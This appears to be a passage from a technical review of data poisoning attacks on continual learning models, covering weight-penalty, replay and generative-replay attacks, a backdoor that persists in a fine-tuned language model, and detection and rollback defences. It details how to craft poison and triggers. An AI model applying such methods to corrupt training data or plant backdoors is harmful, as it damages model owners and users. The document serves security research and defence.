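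They also state that flipped labels do significantly more damage in continual learning than in offline training, where the model learns from all the data at once. Their main experiments compare poisoned continual learners only with clean ones and include no offline model, but the claim is plausible because an offline learner would also see many correctly labelled images from Task 1. They also don't test random noise of the same strength, so some of the damage could come from poor image quality rather than the matched gradients.

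### Attacking without the old data

The attacks described so far need examples of the old task. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement by extracting substitutes from the model. The attacker can read the model's weights and alter every image in the next task, but has none of the earlier data and doesn't know which method protects the old tasks. All the experiments are task-incremental.

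The first stage is model inversion. The attacker picks an old class, starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels until the network confidently assigns it to that class. Many meaningless patterns would pass this test, so the attacker adds terms that favour smooth images and images whose internal statistics match those stored in the network during its original training. This produces a substitute dataset $\hat{D}_t$ for each old task $t$.

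In the second stage the attacker chooses noise $\delta$ for the images of the new task, $T$. The "reckless" version solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} L\big(\hat{D}_t;\ \tilde\theta(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \tilde\theta(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(X_T + \delta,\ Y_T;\ \theta), \quad |\delta| \le \epsilon$$

The problem has two levels. On the inner level, the victim trains on the noisy images and arrives at weights $\tilde\theta$. On the outer level, the attacker adjusts the noise so that those weights perform as badly as possible on the old tasks. The bound $\epsilon$ limits how much each pixel can change.

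A reckless attacker doesn't care whether the model learns the new task. A "cautious" one expects the victim to check, and so subtracts a second term from the quantity to be maximised:

$$\eta\, L\big(X_T,\ Y_T;\ \tilde\theta(\delta)\big)$$

This is the loss on clean images of the new task, with $\eta$ setting how much the attacker cares about it.

Solving the problem exactly would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through a whole training run. Abbasi and colleagues instead replace the run with a single step from the current weights $\theta^*$:

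$$\tilde\theta(\delta) \approx \theta^* - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta L(X_T + \delta,\ Y_T;\ \theta^*)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. They calculate how the loss on the substitute images changes after this step, adjust the noise to raise it, and repeat.

This calculation leaves out the victim's method for preventing forgetting, but for a single step that makes no difference to an attack on EWC. The EWC penalty has zero gradient at $\theta^*$, so it doesn't affect the update until the weights have moved. This may be part of why the noise works against methods the attacker knows nothing about.

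The reasoning behind EWC also suggests which weights the noise has to move. The substitute images have a low loss by design, and near a minimum a change $\Delta_i$ in each weight raises the loss by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i I_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

The noise must change weights with a high importance $I_i$ to do damage in one step, and these are the weights that EWC protects most strongly. From the second step on, the EWC penalty counteracts the attack.

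The substitutes work as well as real data. Against EWC on CIFAR-100, the attack caused 28.8 points of forgetting with substitute images and 28.2 with real images from the old tasks. The simplest form of inversion, without the extra terms, still caused 23.6 points, compared with 5.2 when the model was trained on clean data. Deleting the old data therefore doesn't protect a model from an attacker who can read its weights.

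### How much damage, and how visible

The table gives the main results on CIFAR-100, which Abbasi and colleagues divided into ten tasks of ten classes. They poisoned the last task with $\epsilon = 0.3$. In each cell, the first figure is backward transfer (in points) and the second is accuracy on clean images of the last task (in %). They tested EWC and four other methods that penalise changes to weights.

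| Method | Clean | Random noise | Cautious | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 / 68 | −12.2 / 58 | −24.7 / 42 | −29.1 / 26 |
| AFEC | −2.9 / 66 | −14.4 / 52 | −24.2 / 49 | −24.6 / 37 |
| ANCL | −0.1 / 82 | −3.6 / 69 | −6.2 / 54 | −30.4 / 44 |
| MAS | −1.8 / 63 | −9.6 / 68 | −22.8 / 51 | −17.9 / 45 |
| RWalk | −6.0 / 70 | −25.5 / 49 | −32.5 / 47 | −21.6 / 54 |

The random-noise column is a control that the earlier papers lacked. For EWC, random noise accounts for 7 of the 24 points of extra forgetting caused by the reckless attack. For RWalk, it did more damage than the reckless attack. In the other 14 combinations of method and benchmark at this noise level, the reckless attack did more damage than random noise, so the design of the noise clearly matters. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, random noise had no effect on EWC (−5.1), while the cautious and reckless attacks lowered backward transfer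 to −9.5 and −12.6. This result makes it less likely that poor image quality explains the damage in the earlier papers, whose noise was no stronger.

The reckless attack caused less forgetting than the cautious one in 6 of the 15 combinations, although it aims only at forgetting and so should always cause more. The one-step approximation may be too crude to distinguish the two goals reliably, or the differences may be due to chance, since the results don't include the spread over repeated runs.

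At $\epsilon = 0.3$ the noise is plain to see, although Abbasi and colleagues describe the noise bound as a way to keep the attack inconspicuous. Each colour value may change by up to 30% of its full range, or about 76 of 255 levels, ten times as much as in the faint frame that Umer and Polikar used as an invisible trigger. The main experiments put this noise on every image in the task, though someone might still blame it on a bad camera. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the noise is much harder to notice, but it also does far less damage.

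Accuracy on the new task also reveals the attack. With EWC, it fell from 68% to 42% even under the cautious attack, which is designed to preserve it. An owner with clean test images would probably investigate, unless they didn't know what accuracy to expect on a new task.

The attack was also weaker when the model had already learned more tasks. With CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, poisoning the 10th task caused 17.5 points of forgetting, and poisoning the 20th caused 14.0. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned task being a smaller share of all the data. But the learner trains on one task at a time, so that share shouldn't matter much. A likelier cause is that EWC's penalty covers more tasks by then and so limits changes to the shared weights more strongly.

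### Ordinary blur

The attacker in *BrainWash* needs the model's weights and a fair amount of computing power. Pawlak and colleagues studied an attacker who has neither. This attacker supplies the images for one task, knows nothing about the model or the other tasks, and alters the images with a standard effect such as Gaussian blur.

The experiments are class-incremental and test two main versions of the attack. One blurs every class in the later task. The other, called "bait", blurs only half the classes. In a task of cats and dogs where only the cats are blurred, the network can label every image correctly by learning that blurred means cat, without learning anything about cats.

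The table gives the full results, as final accuracy in %, of the earlier comparison between a network that trains on all of CIFAR-10 at once and one that learns the five pairs of classes in sequence using Learning without Forgetting. The attack is on the third pair.

| Training | Attack | Poisoned pair | Earlier pairs | Later pairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | 93.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
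| | Both classes blurred | 0.1 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 74.9 |
| | One class blurred | 46.2 | 93.8 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| In sequence | None | 50.2 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| | Both classes blurred | 39.9 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| | One class blurred | 41.9 | 43.8 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

Blurring the images of a single class reduced the continual learner's total accuracy from 60.5% to 46.0%, and most of the loss was in classes the attacker did not alter.

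Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning. This is true for the other classes but not for overall accuracy. Blurring both classes lowered overall accuracy by 18 points in the network trained on all classes together, but by only 3 in the continual learner. The same shortcut probably explains the difference. When the other eight classes are sharp, blur identifies the poisoned pair perfectly, so the network never assigns a sharp photograph to either of them. A continual learner that sees the two blurred classes on their own can't use blur to tell them apart.

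The bait version is sometimes weaker. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, blurring all 20 classes in a task lowered total accuracy by 11.6 points, while blurring half of them lowered it by 6.2. Using five different effects instead of one usually weakened the attack.

The attack's main limitation is the amount of poison it needs. On CIFAR-100, the bait version corrupts all the images in five of a task's ten classes, or 5% of the whole dataset. Corrupting 80% of those images, or 4% of the dataset, did much less harm, presumably because some images of those classes were still sharp, so blur and class didn't always go together. An attacker therefore needs control of nearly every image of a class. The blur also has to be strong, since the mildest of the five levels had almost no effect outside the poisoned task. The same conditions could arise by accident if a supplier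 photographed some of the classes with a badly focused camera.

### Whether stronger protection helps

Li and Ditzler call the weight penalty a "natural defense" against poisoned images, because it resists any change to the weights. Two groups have since tested this by varying the penalty strength $\lambda$, and their results seem to conflict.

Abbasi and colleagues trained EWC models on nine CIFAR-100 tasks at several values of $\lambda$ and then poisoned the tenth. The attack increased forgetting at every value. Raising $\lambda$ weakened the attack slightly but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, so they reject a high $\lambda$ as a defence. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points and reduced it on later ones from 12.6 to 7.4.

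The two experiments differ in what $\lambda$ controls. In the *BrainWash* experiment, it sets how strongly EWC penalizes changes to the network's weights. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiment, it evidently scales the distillation term in Learning without Forgetting, because the figures at $\lambda = 10$ match their main CIFAR-100 results for that method. Distillation acts only on the new task's images, so if half of them are blurred, a higher $\lambda$ makes the network reproduce its old answers to blurred photographs, which may do little to preserve its answers to sharp ones. EWC's penalty doesn't depend on the new images, so the attacker can't misdirect it this way.

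A second difference is how much more the attack could make the model forget. A class-incremental learner whose weights are completely free to change forgets its earlier tasks even without an attack, so an attack can do little extra damage, and it can do none if the weights are frozen. The damage must therefore be greatest when the weights are only partly constrained.

An invented example with one weight shows the pattern. Suppose the old task works best with the weight at 0. A clean new task pulls the weight towards 1, and a poisoned one pulls it towards 2. With a penalty of $\lambda F \theta^2$, the weight settles at

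$$\theta = \frac{t}{1 + 2\lambda F}$$

where $t$ is 1 or 2. Suppose also that accuracy on the old task falls in a straight line from 100% at $\theta = 0$ to nothing at $\theta = 1$, and stays there for higher values.

| $2\lambda F$ | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Damage from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 9 | 90 | 80 | 10 |

In this example, the measured damage from the attack first rises and then falls as the penalty gets stronger. Accuracy on the old task under attack never falls as the penalty increases, so stronger protection is better for the owner even where it increases the measured damage.

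The two experiments probably lie on opposite sides of the peak. Pawlak and colleagues worked in the class-incremental setting, where weak protection saves very little. At $\lambda = 10$, their clean model got 30.6% on the earlier tasks, so a drop of 7.1 points is 23% of what it knew. The drop of 3.1 points at $\lambda = 1$ would be the same proportion if the clean model there scored about 13%. Abbasi and colleagues used the task-incremental setting, where even unprotected networks tend to remember a good deal, and their best $\lambda$ for ordinary learning was already 500,000. (The two scales aren't comparable, but it shows that they were not testing weak penalties.)

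The experiments also measured damage to different tasks. *BrainWash* poisons the final task, so it can't measure any effect on later ones. Pawlak and colleagues poisoned the fourth of six tasks, and the average drop across the other five was 6.9 points at $\lambda = 1$ and 7.2 at $\lambda = 10$. Stronger protection hardly changed the total damage and mostly shifted it from the later tasks to the earlier ones.

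The reason the later tasks suffered less is uncertain. A network with stronger protection changes less during the poisoned task, so it may start the next one less damaged. But it also generally learns new tasks less well, so it has less accuracy to lose on them.

Kluss gives a reason to expect the opposite. In one of the learning-blocker attacks, the attacker alters images in the current task to push them away from the label of a future class. Learning that class later requires a large change to the weights, which the mechanism that prevents forgetting resists. If this is right, stronger protection against forgetting should increase the harm to later tasks. Kluss tested the attack only on replay-based methods, so the results don't settle how $\lambda$ affects it. Blurring images may also have a different effect from deliberately pushing them away from a label.

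One could test which explanation is right by running the same attack on EWC and Learning without Forgetting at increasing values of $\lambda$, starting from 0, and reporting clean and poisoned accuracy at each value. If the one-weight example generalizes, the damage to earlier tasks under EWC should rise and then fall as $\lambda$ increases, while poisoned accuracy keeps improving. If distillation on poisoned images is itself harmful, poisoned accuracy should at some point fall as $\lambda$ increases.

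*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* also identifies a theoretical limit on a family of quadratic penalties that includes EWC. The best penalty strength has to balance three sources of error: real differences between tasks, drift that the model has already accumulated, and the attacker's noise. A stronger penalty reduces the effect of the noise but makes the drift harder to correct. If the attacker can poison a fixed share of all tasks and shift their data in a consistent direction, no penalty in the family can guarantee that the model's error shrinks to the lowest possible level, even when all the clean tasks are alike. The learner can't distinguish the attacker's shift from a genuine change in the data, so a penalty that resists one also resists the other. An infinitely strong penalty blocks the attack completely by freezing the weights, which also prevents the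 model from learning the task.

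## Attacks on replayed memories

Unlike a weight penalty, replay leaves the weights free to change. It keeps retraining the model on earlier tasks, which can repair damage from a poisoned batch. But replay reuses the same stored examples in every later task, so an attacker who corrupts them once influences all later training.

With the settings that *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) used on split CIFAR-10, the model trains on each stored image about 156 times per task on average, but on each new image only ten times. Each task has 10,000 new images, and ten passes through them in batches of 64 make about 1,560 batches. With every batch, the model also trains on 50 of the 500 stored images.

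Repetition alone doesn't decide what the model learns, because correct examples recur just as often. Suppose that a share $q$ of the stored examples of one class have wrong labels, spread evenly over $k$ other classes, and that the model can't tell these examples from the rest. Training pushes the predicted probabilities towards the label frequencies, so the true label gets $1-q$ and each wrong label gets $q/k$. The model still answers correctly if

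$$1-q > \frac{q}{k} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The attacker has to corrupt at least half of the examples if all the wrong labels name the same class, or seven eighths if the wrong labels are spread over seven classes. But real networks can memorise single examples, so a few bad entries may still cause errors on inputs that closely resemble them.

### A generator that loses the trigger

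Generative replay stores no past examples for an attacker to alter, but an attacker can poison the generator through ordinary training data. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, designed an attack that lets the model learn the current task well but makes it forget that task once the next one begins, when the learner no longer has the original data.

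Simply flipping labels would give the attack away. When Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels on split MNIST, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards. (This is a surprisingly large drop, since three quarters of the labels were still correct.) Their own attack hides the false labels behind a trigger:

1. The attacker takes 25% of the current task's images, adds a faint trigger to each and gives it a wrong label. A small network draws a different trigger for every image, changing up to 5% of the pixels.
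2. On another 15% of the images, the attacker adds a trigger designed for some other image and keeps the true label. The classifier thus learns that a trigger counts only on its own image.
3. The classifier learns to give wrong labels only to images with their own triggers. Clean test images have no trigger, so accuracy on the current task stays near 100%.
4. The generator trains on the same data. It learns the wrong labels but mostly fails to reproduce the triggers.
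5. During later tasks, the classifier trains on the generated examples. Without the triggers, nothing separates the mislabelled images from ordinary ones, so the classifier learns wrong labels for ordinary images.

The attacker doesn't need to change the model's inputs after training, unlike in Umer and Polikar's trigger attacks on generative replay. The attacker also can't see the victim's classifier or generator, and trains stand-ins for both. But the attacker alters up to 40% of the images in every task, and a person who looked through the data would find a quarter of the labels wrong.

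Kang and colleagues tested the fourth step separately on split MNIST. They trained detectors, about 97% accurate, to recognise triggered images, and applied them to the generator's output. When the trigger was a fixed white square, it was about as common in the generated images as in the training images. With image-specific triggers, only 40% of the generated images contained one even when 90% of the training images did. A new classifier trained on generated images misclassified every image with the white square, but the image-specific triggers had no effect on it.

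The generator also learned to reproduce shapes in random colours and positions, so varying a trigger isn't enough to stop the generator from reproducing it. The trigger has to depend on the image in a complicated way. A simple trigger can survive generative replay intact, at least for the single round of generation in this test, but Guo and colleagues found that fixed patches faded over several tasks.

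### How much the model forgot

On split MNIST, accuracy on past tasks fell to about 25%, while it stayed high with clean replay. With triggers and false labels on 15% of the images and mismatched triggers on 10%, accuracy fell to about 30%. When each share was 5%, accuracy stayed above 70%.

In the clearest comparison, a model was trained on clothing and then on digits. After the second task, its accuracy on clothing was 14% without replay, 66% with clean replay and 17% with poisoned replay. On split CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks was 0% both without replay and with poisoned replay. Poisoning the replayed memories therefore cancels replay's protection against forgetting, but leaves the model no worse off than one without replay.

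In another split MNIST experiment, the attacker's stand-in classifier had a different design from the victim's. With 5% of each kind of poison, accuracy on past tasks fell from 90% to 35%. Oddly, an attacker whose stand-in matched the victim's design did less damage, leaving accuracy above 70% at the same rates. The victim's network may have differed between the two experiments.

Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain so much forgetting. Kang and colleagues checked the generated examples with a classifier trained on clean digits, and its predictions differed from the labels for only 24% of them. By the calculation above, a model trained on these examples should still classify most old digits correctly, because the correct label remains by far the most common one for each class.

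The quality of the generated images may matter more than mislabelling. Kang and colleagues note that the generator tends to turn the triggers into random noise. A model that sees old classes only as noisy images and new classes mostly as clean ones could learn to assign every clean image to a new class. This would explain the 0% on CIFAR-10 better than mislabelling does. Checking which classes the model wrongly assigned to clean images of old classes would show which explanation is right.

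The noise also helps the attack evade filtering. A filter that removed unusual-looking examples easily caught clean images with flipped labels, but it failed on the generated ones. Accuracy on past tasks stayed below 50% whether the filter removed 15%, 25% or 35% of the replayed images.

### Choosing what to replay

An attacker can also try to cause forgetting without altering any data, by controlling which stored examples the model replays. Sharshar and colleagues assume an insider who has taken over the program that selects these examples. The insider can read the stored labels and a log of the model's recent loss on each example, but can't change the images, the labels or the model.

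A monitor checks that the number of replayed examples stays the same and that the mix of classes stays close to normal. Let $p_{0,c}$ be the normal share of class $c$ in the replayed examples, $p_c$ the share the attacker chooses, and $u_c$ the model's recent average loss on that class. The attacker solves

$$\max_p\ \sum_c u_c\,p_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(p,\,p_0) \le \delta$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two mixes and $\delta$ is the most that the monitor allows. Sharshar and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1 and measured the distance in two ways. The first is total variation,

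$$\text{TV}(p,\,p_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - p_{0,c}|$$

which is the share of replay that moves from some classes to others. If a batch normally includes five stored images from each of ten classes, a limit of 0.1 lets the attacker move five images. That is enough to drop the class with the lowest loss and double the one with the highest.

The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_c p_c \log(p_c/p_{0,c})$. The best mix under this limit is

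$$p_c \propto p_{0,c}\,e^{\alpha u_c}$$

with $\alpha$ as large as the limit permits. It spreads the change over all the classes instead of removing some entirely. In both versions the attacker then rounds the shares to whole numbers of images and, within each class, favours the images with the highest loss. The attacker also keeps the average over any ten consecutive batches within the limit.

The table shows final accuracy (in %) without an attack and under the KL version, averaged over five runs. ER is plain experience replay, and the other three methods add further safeguards to it. CORe50 is a set of images of 50 objects.

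| Method | CIFAR-10 | CORe50 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 50.4 / 29.3 | 55.4 / 32.5 | 35.2 / 20.3 | 17.0 / 8.2 |
| SCR | 59.6 / 31.1 | 52.9 / 28.5 | 33.5 / 21.5 | 22.5 / 11.4 |
| DER++ | 64.0 / 33.1 | 61.7 / 30.1 | 33.1 / 18.7 | 21.8 / 10.2 |
| ER-ACE | 65.2 / 34.2 | 68.7 / 36.0 | 44.2 / 23.3 | 23.5 / 13.1 |

The attack reduced every method's accuracy by between a third and just over half. A model that correctly classified only the last of CIFAR-10's five tasks would score about 20%, so ER had lost most of the benefit of replay. Its backward transfer fell from −55 to −83 points.

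Sharshar and colleagues describe ER-ACE as typically the most robust method, and it kept the highest accuracy under attack. But the attack increased its forgetting more than that of any other method on all four benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, its backward transfer fell from −15 to −57. ER-ACE forgot the least without an attack, so its forgetting had the most room to increase.

The total-variation version usually did slightly more damage but was easier to detect. Sharshar and colleagues counted a run as highly stealthy if 95% of its batches used at most 5% of the permitted distance. Twelve of the 16 KL runs met this standard, compared with 8 of the 16 total-variation runs.

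These stealth figures make it hard to tell what caused the forgetting. With ER-ACE on CIFAR-10, 95% of the batches in the total-variation version had a distance of at most 0.004, which is 4% of the limit. Swapping one of the 50 replayed images for an image of another class changes the mix by 0.02. The class mix was therefore almost exactly normal in nearly every batch.

The remaining possible cause is the choice of images within each class, which the monitor doesn't check. But when Sharshar and colleagues favoured high-loss examples without the rest of the attack, accuracy rose from 65% to 69%. Many learners replay hard examples for this reason. A record of which images the model replayed, and how often, would help to identify the cause. Until the cause is known, the experiments are better evidence that control over selection can do harm than that Amnesia does harm in the way its design suggests.

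Larger stores made the attack stronger. Sharshar and colleagues attribute this to the wider choice of examples within each class, but they seem to have changed the batch size along with the store size, so either could be responsible.

### Flipping every stored label

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker with write access to the stored examples. The model classifies network traffic records as harmless or as one of seven kinds of attack. It learns these eight classes in four tasks of two classes each and keeps 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training records for replay.

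After each task, the attacker changes every stored label to a randomly chosen wrong one. The percentages therefore give the size of the store, not the share of it that the attacker corrupts. The table shows final accuracy (in %) on all eight classes.

| Share of each class stored | Clean store | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | – |
| 1% | 99.49 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 99.87 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 99.94 | 0.52 |

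The last task accounts for 0.52% of the test records, so the attacked model got that task right and nearly everything else wrong. Ariffin and colleagues instead conclude that the model couldn't learn even the current task and put almost all records in a single class.

Another of their measures, macro-F1, contradicts this. It gives each class a score from 0 to 1 for how accurately the model identifies it, then averages the eight scores. A model that put everything in one class would score above 0 only on that class, so its average could be at most 0.125. The attacked model averaged 0.207 or more. Its accuracy on the first three tasks was close to zero, so it must have recognised both classes of the last task well.

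The model without replay averaged only 0.001 because it assigned nearly all traffic to the last task's classes. The attacked model evidently still distinguished older traffic from the last task's but mislabeled the older traffic. Here $q = 1$ in the earlier calculation, so the correct label never appears among the replayed examples and the model learns not to predict it. The flipped labels in Li and Ditzler's erasure attack had the same effect.

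These results don't show whether a larger store is safer, because the attacker corrupted the whole store at every size and accuracy had already reached its minimum at 1%. An attacker who could change only a fixed number of records would probably do less damage to a larger store, where correct records would outnumber the corrupted ones. Testing this would require flipping only some of the labels.

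Write access to every stored record is a strong assumption. An attacker with that access could lower accuracy just as far by deleting the store, since a model without replay also scores 0.52%. Someone who only supplies data for one task has much less influence. If the learner stores a random sample of each task, the poisoned share of that task's stored examples will roughly match the poisoned share of the supplied data, and examples from earlier tasks stay clean. Ariffin and colleagues also mention a compromised labelling process, which could corrupt several tasks without access to the store.

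Flipping all the labels is also easy to notice, because accuracy collapses. Ariffin and colleagues therefore tested a less noticeable attack with the same access. They altered the packet timings in some stored records and labelled them harmless, so that an intruder could later evade detection by sending packets with the same timing. Overall accuracy was still 99.9% with the smallest store and 97.8% with the largest.

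In six of nine tests, an estimated 95% to 100% of the triggered attack traffic passed as harmless. The other three estimates were impossible, at 150%, 199% and 220%. The method subtracts the errors of a separately trained clean model and divides by the number of newly triggered records. It is unreliable when that number is small or when older triggered records remain in the test data. The six plausible figures come from the same method, so they are approximate too. Both attacks were tested on a single dataset with one random seed.

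### What clean stored examples protect

Pawlak and colleagues provide the main counterevidence. Blurring the images of one CIFAR-10 task did almost no harm to the other tasks when the learner stored 2,000 examples. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on later tasks also stayed within half a point of the clean run. The other tasks were equally safe with GDumb, a method that trains a new model on the stored examples alone.

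Accuracy on the poisoned task itself fell further with replay than without it. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred both classes of the third CIFAR-10 pair, accuracy on that pair fell from 74.8% to 0% with replay, but by only about ten points with Learning without Forgetting and no stored images. The stored images of other classes were sharp, so the model could use blur as a shortcut for recognizing that pair, as did the network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once. Later replay couldn't correct this, because all the stored examples of that pair were blurred.

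Whether the store increased or reduced the total damage therefore depended on the attack. When the attacker blurred both classes, overall accuracy fell by 14.5 points with the store and 2.7 without it. When the attacker blurred only one class, it fell by 7.8 points with the store and 14.5 without it. Replay protects a task only as far as the stored data for that task are trustworthy, because replaying poisoned data trains the model on it again.

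Keeping the store clean does not prevent every attack. Abbasi and colleagues report that BrainWash, whose attacker can read the model's weights, also increases forgetting in methods that use replay. A clean store can also preserve a backdoor that the model already has, as it did when Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model.

A clean store also doesn't protect classes that the model has yet to learn. In one of the learning-blocker attacks that Kluss tested on replay methods, the attacker labels images in the current task as a future class, such as labelling a handwritten 2 as a 9. The attacker needs no access to the store or the model. A learner that keeps examples from each task may save some of these 2s as 9s, and will then replay them alongside the real 9s when those arrive.

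## Detecting poisoned tasks and triggered inputs

The owner of an ordinary model routinely checks for poison by removing training examples that look unusual and measuring accuracy on examples held back from training. Continual learning weakens both checks because one supplier may provide and poison a whole task. A filter then has few clean examples for comparison, and the held-back examples contain the same poison.

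Pawlak and colleagues measured how misleading the second check can be. When they blurred half of the ten classes in a new CIFAR-100 task, accuracy on sharp test images of that task fell from 79% to 52%. Accuracy on images held back from the poisoned batch still looked reasonable, and an owner would normally have only that figure. Nobody knows in advance how hard a new task will be, so a middling score wouldn't seem suspicious. If the old data are gone, the owner can't measure the damage to earlier classes either.

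### A trusted test set for old classes

The simplest remedy is to keep some clean images of every old class out of suppliers' reach and test the model on them after each task. This would expose crude erasure attacks at once. When Liu and Ditzler added 5% of mislabelled old digits to the last two tasks of rotated MNIST, EWC's accuracy on Task 1 fell from 63% to 33%. Even with only 100 test images, the sampling error is about five points, so the owner would notice the drop.

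The damage from weaker attacks can fall within the normal variation between training runs. An attack using 1% noisy, correctly labelled images lowered EWC's accuracy on Task 1 by only 3.5 points. The average accuracy over ten clean runs had a margin of error of 3.25 points, so single clean runs must have differed by several points. An owner who trains one model could not tell this attack from ordinary forgetting, however large the test set.

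Testing on clean data also fails to reveal triggers. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, the trigger still worked every time after the clean-up round, but the poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on sentiment, compared with 94.0% for a model with no backdoor.

Many owners could not keep such a test set, because their old data are private or lost. Those who can will be tempted to use it for replay. Replayed images no longer give an independent test, so they would have to set some images aside for testing only.

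### Filtering the incoming data

Liu and Ditzler tested whether standard filters could find their own poison before training. They poisoned 1% of a task and let each filter remove between 1% and 5% of the images. One benchmark used only the digits 0 and 1 from rotated MNIST, and the other used CIFAR-10 photographs. They tried four filters:

- The distance filter removes the images farthest from the centre of their labelled class.
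- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the bulk of the data and removes what lies outside.
- An isolation forest splits the data at random and removes the images that end up alone after few splits.
- The local outlier factor removes images in sparser regions than their nearest neighbours.

The table shows the percentage of poisoned images each filter removed when it could discard 5% of the task's images. The filters compared images by their features in a network trained on the first task. Discarding images at random would remove 5% of the poisoned images.

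| Filter | Digits, flipped labels | Digits, noisy images | Photographs, flipped labels | Photographs, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class centre | 96.4 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 4.5 |
| One-class SVM | 66.0 | 18.2 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Isolation forest | 81.7 | 6.8 | 59.4 | 2.6 |
| Local outlier factor | 29.8 | 7.6 | 16.5 | 2.9 |

A 0 labelled as a 1 lies far from the other 1s, so the distance filter finds it easily. The filter did even better on raw pixels, removing 98.5% of the digits with flipped labels. The noisy images keep their true labels and change little, and most of the filters were barely better than chance at finding them, or worse than chance.

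The one-class SVM caught 58% of the noisy photographs, which surprised Liu and Ditzler. It caught 34% of the poison even when it could remove only 1% of the images. But the noise did the least harm on this benchmark. On the digits, where the noise did more harm, the same filter caught 18%.

These figures measure the share of poison removed, not the accuracy of a model trained on the remaining data. A little leftover poison can matter, since flipping the labels on even 1% of the data severely damaged generative replay. False alarms matter little here because, although at least four fifths of the discarded images were clean, a task can usually spare 4% of its images.

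Filters of this kind would fail against Pawlak and colleagues' blur attack. If every image of a class is blurred, none stands out. If 95% are blurred, the sharp images are the outliers, and removing them would strengthen the attack, which works best when no sharp images are left.

### Checking how far a task moved the model

Pawlak and colleagues check how training changes the model instead of inspecting the data. The owner saves a copy of the model before each task, trains on the task, and compares the two versions. If the change looks suspicious, the owner restores the saved copy and skips the task.

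To compare the versions, the owner runs the new task's images through both and averages the activations (the outputs of the network's units) in each layer. Let $d_\ell$ be the distance between the two averages in layer $\ell$. Pawlak and colleagues plot the running total of these distances against the layer number and measure the angle of the line from the first layer to the last. With $L$ layers,

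$$\tan(\text{angle}) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L} d_\ell$$

The angle is therefore another way to express the average shift in all layers after the first. To set a threshold, the owner trains several times on an early task assumed to be clean, using different random seeds, and takes the largest angle. Any later task with a larger angle counts as poisoned.

This threshold detected 80% of tasks in which every class was blurred and 60% of those in which half the classes were. Accuracy across clean and poisoned tasks was 92.3% and 86.2%, respectively. Pawlak and colleagues state that 8% of their test tasks were poisoned. If so, a detector that flagged nothing would be 92% accurate, and theirs would be of little use.

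However, the published percentages fit a different mix, with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones (31% poisoned). Classifying 44 of the clean tasks and 16 of the poisoned ones correctly gives an accuracy of 60/65, or 92.3%. For the half-blurred tasks, accuracy is 56/65, or 86.2%. A detector that never raised an alarm would score only 69% on this test set, so this one is clearly useful. Only one of its 17 alarms was false in the first case, and one of 13 for the half-blurred tasks.

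Poisoned tasks are probably much rarer in practice, which makes a larger share of the alarms false. If $p$ is the share of tasks that are poisoned, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate on clean tasks, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are false} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,s}$$

The table applies this formula with $p = 0.08$ to four of the thresholds that Pawlak and colleagues tried. The last two columns give the percentage of rollbacks that would discard a clean task.

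| Threshold, from the clean task's angles | False alarms | Detected, all classes blurred | Detected, half blurred | Mistaken, all blurred | Mistaken, half blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | 1 of 45 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 24 | 30 |
| 90th percentile | 1 of 45 | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Largest minus interquartile range | 4 of 45 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 52 | 59 |
| 75th percentile | 9 of 45 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 71 | 74 |

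If only 1% of tasks were poisoned, about three quarters of rollbacks would be mistaken even with the first threshold. These estimates are rough, because one false alarm among 45 tasks is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 12%. If the rate were that high and 8% of tasks were poisoned by blurring all their classes, 63% of rollbacks would discard clean tasks.

### What a rollback costs

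Restoring the old copy undoes the damage to other classes, but the model then cannot recognize the new ones. Pawlak and colleagues report detection rates but not the final accuracy of a learner that used rollback. Their attack results allow an estimate of that accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with Learning without Forgetting, the clean model ended with 61.7% accuracy on the fourth of six tasks and averaged 46.2% on the other five. After an attack that blurred the whole fourth task, these figures fell to 45.5% and 37.8%.

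A rollback would return the other five tasks to about 46% and leave the fourth at zero. The average over all six would then be 38.5%, compared with 39.1% if the owner had kept the poisoned task. The figure after a rollback might be a little higher, because the model would have fewer classes to remember. Rolling back is therefore worthwhile mainly if the owner can get clean replacement data, or cares more about the old classes than the new. A mistaken rollback would lower average accuracy by about ten points.

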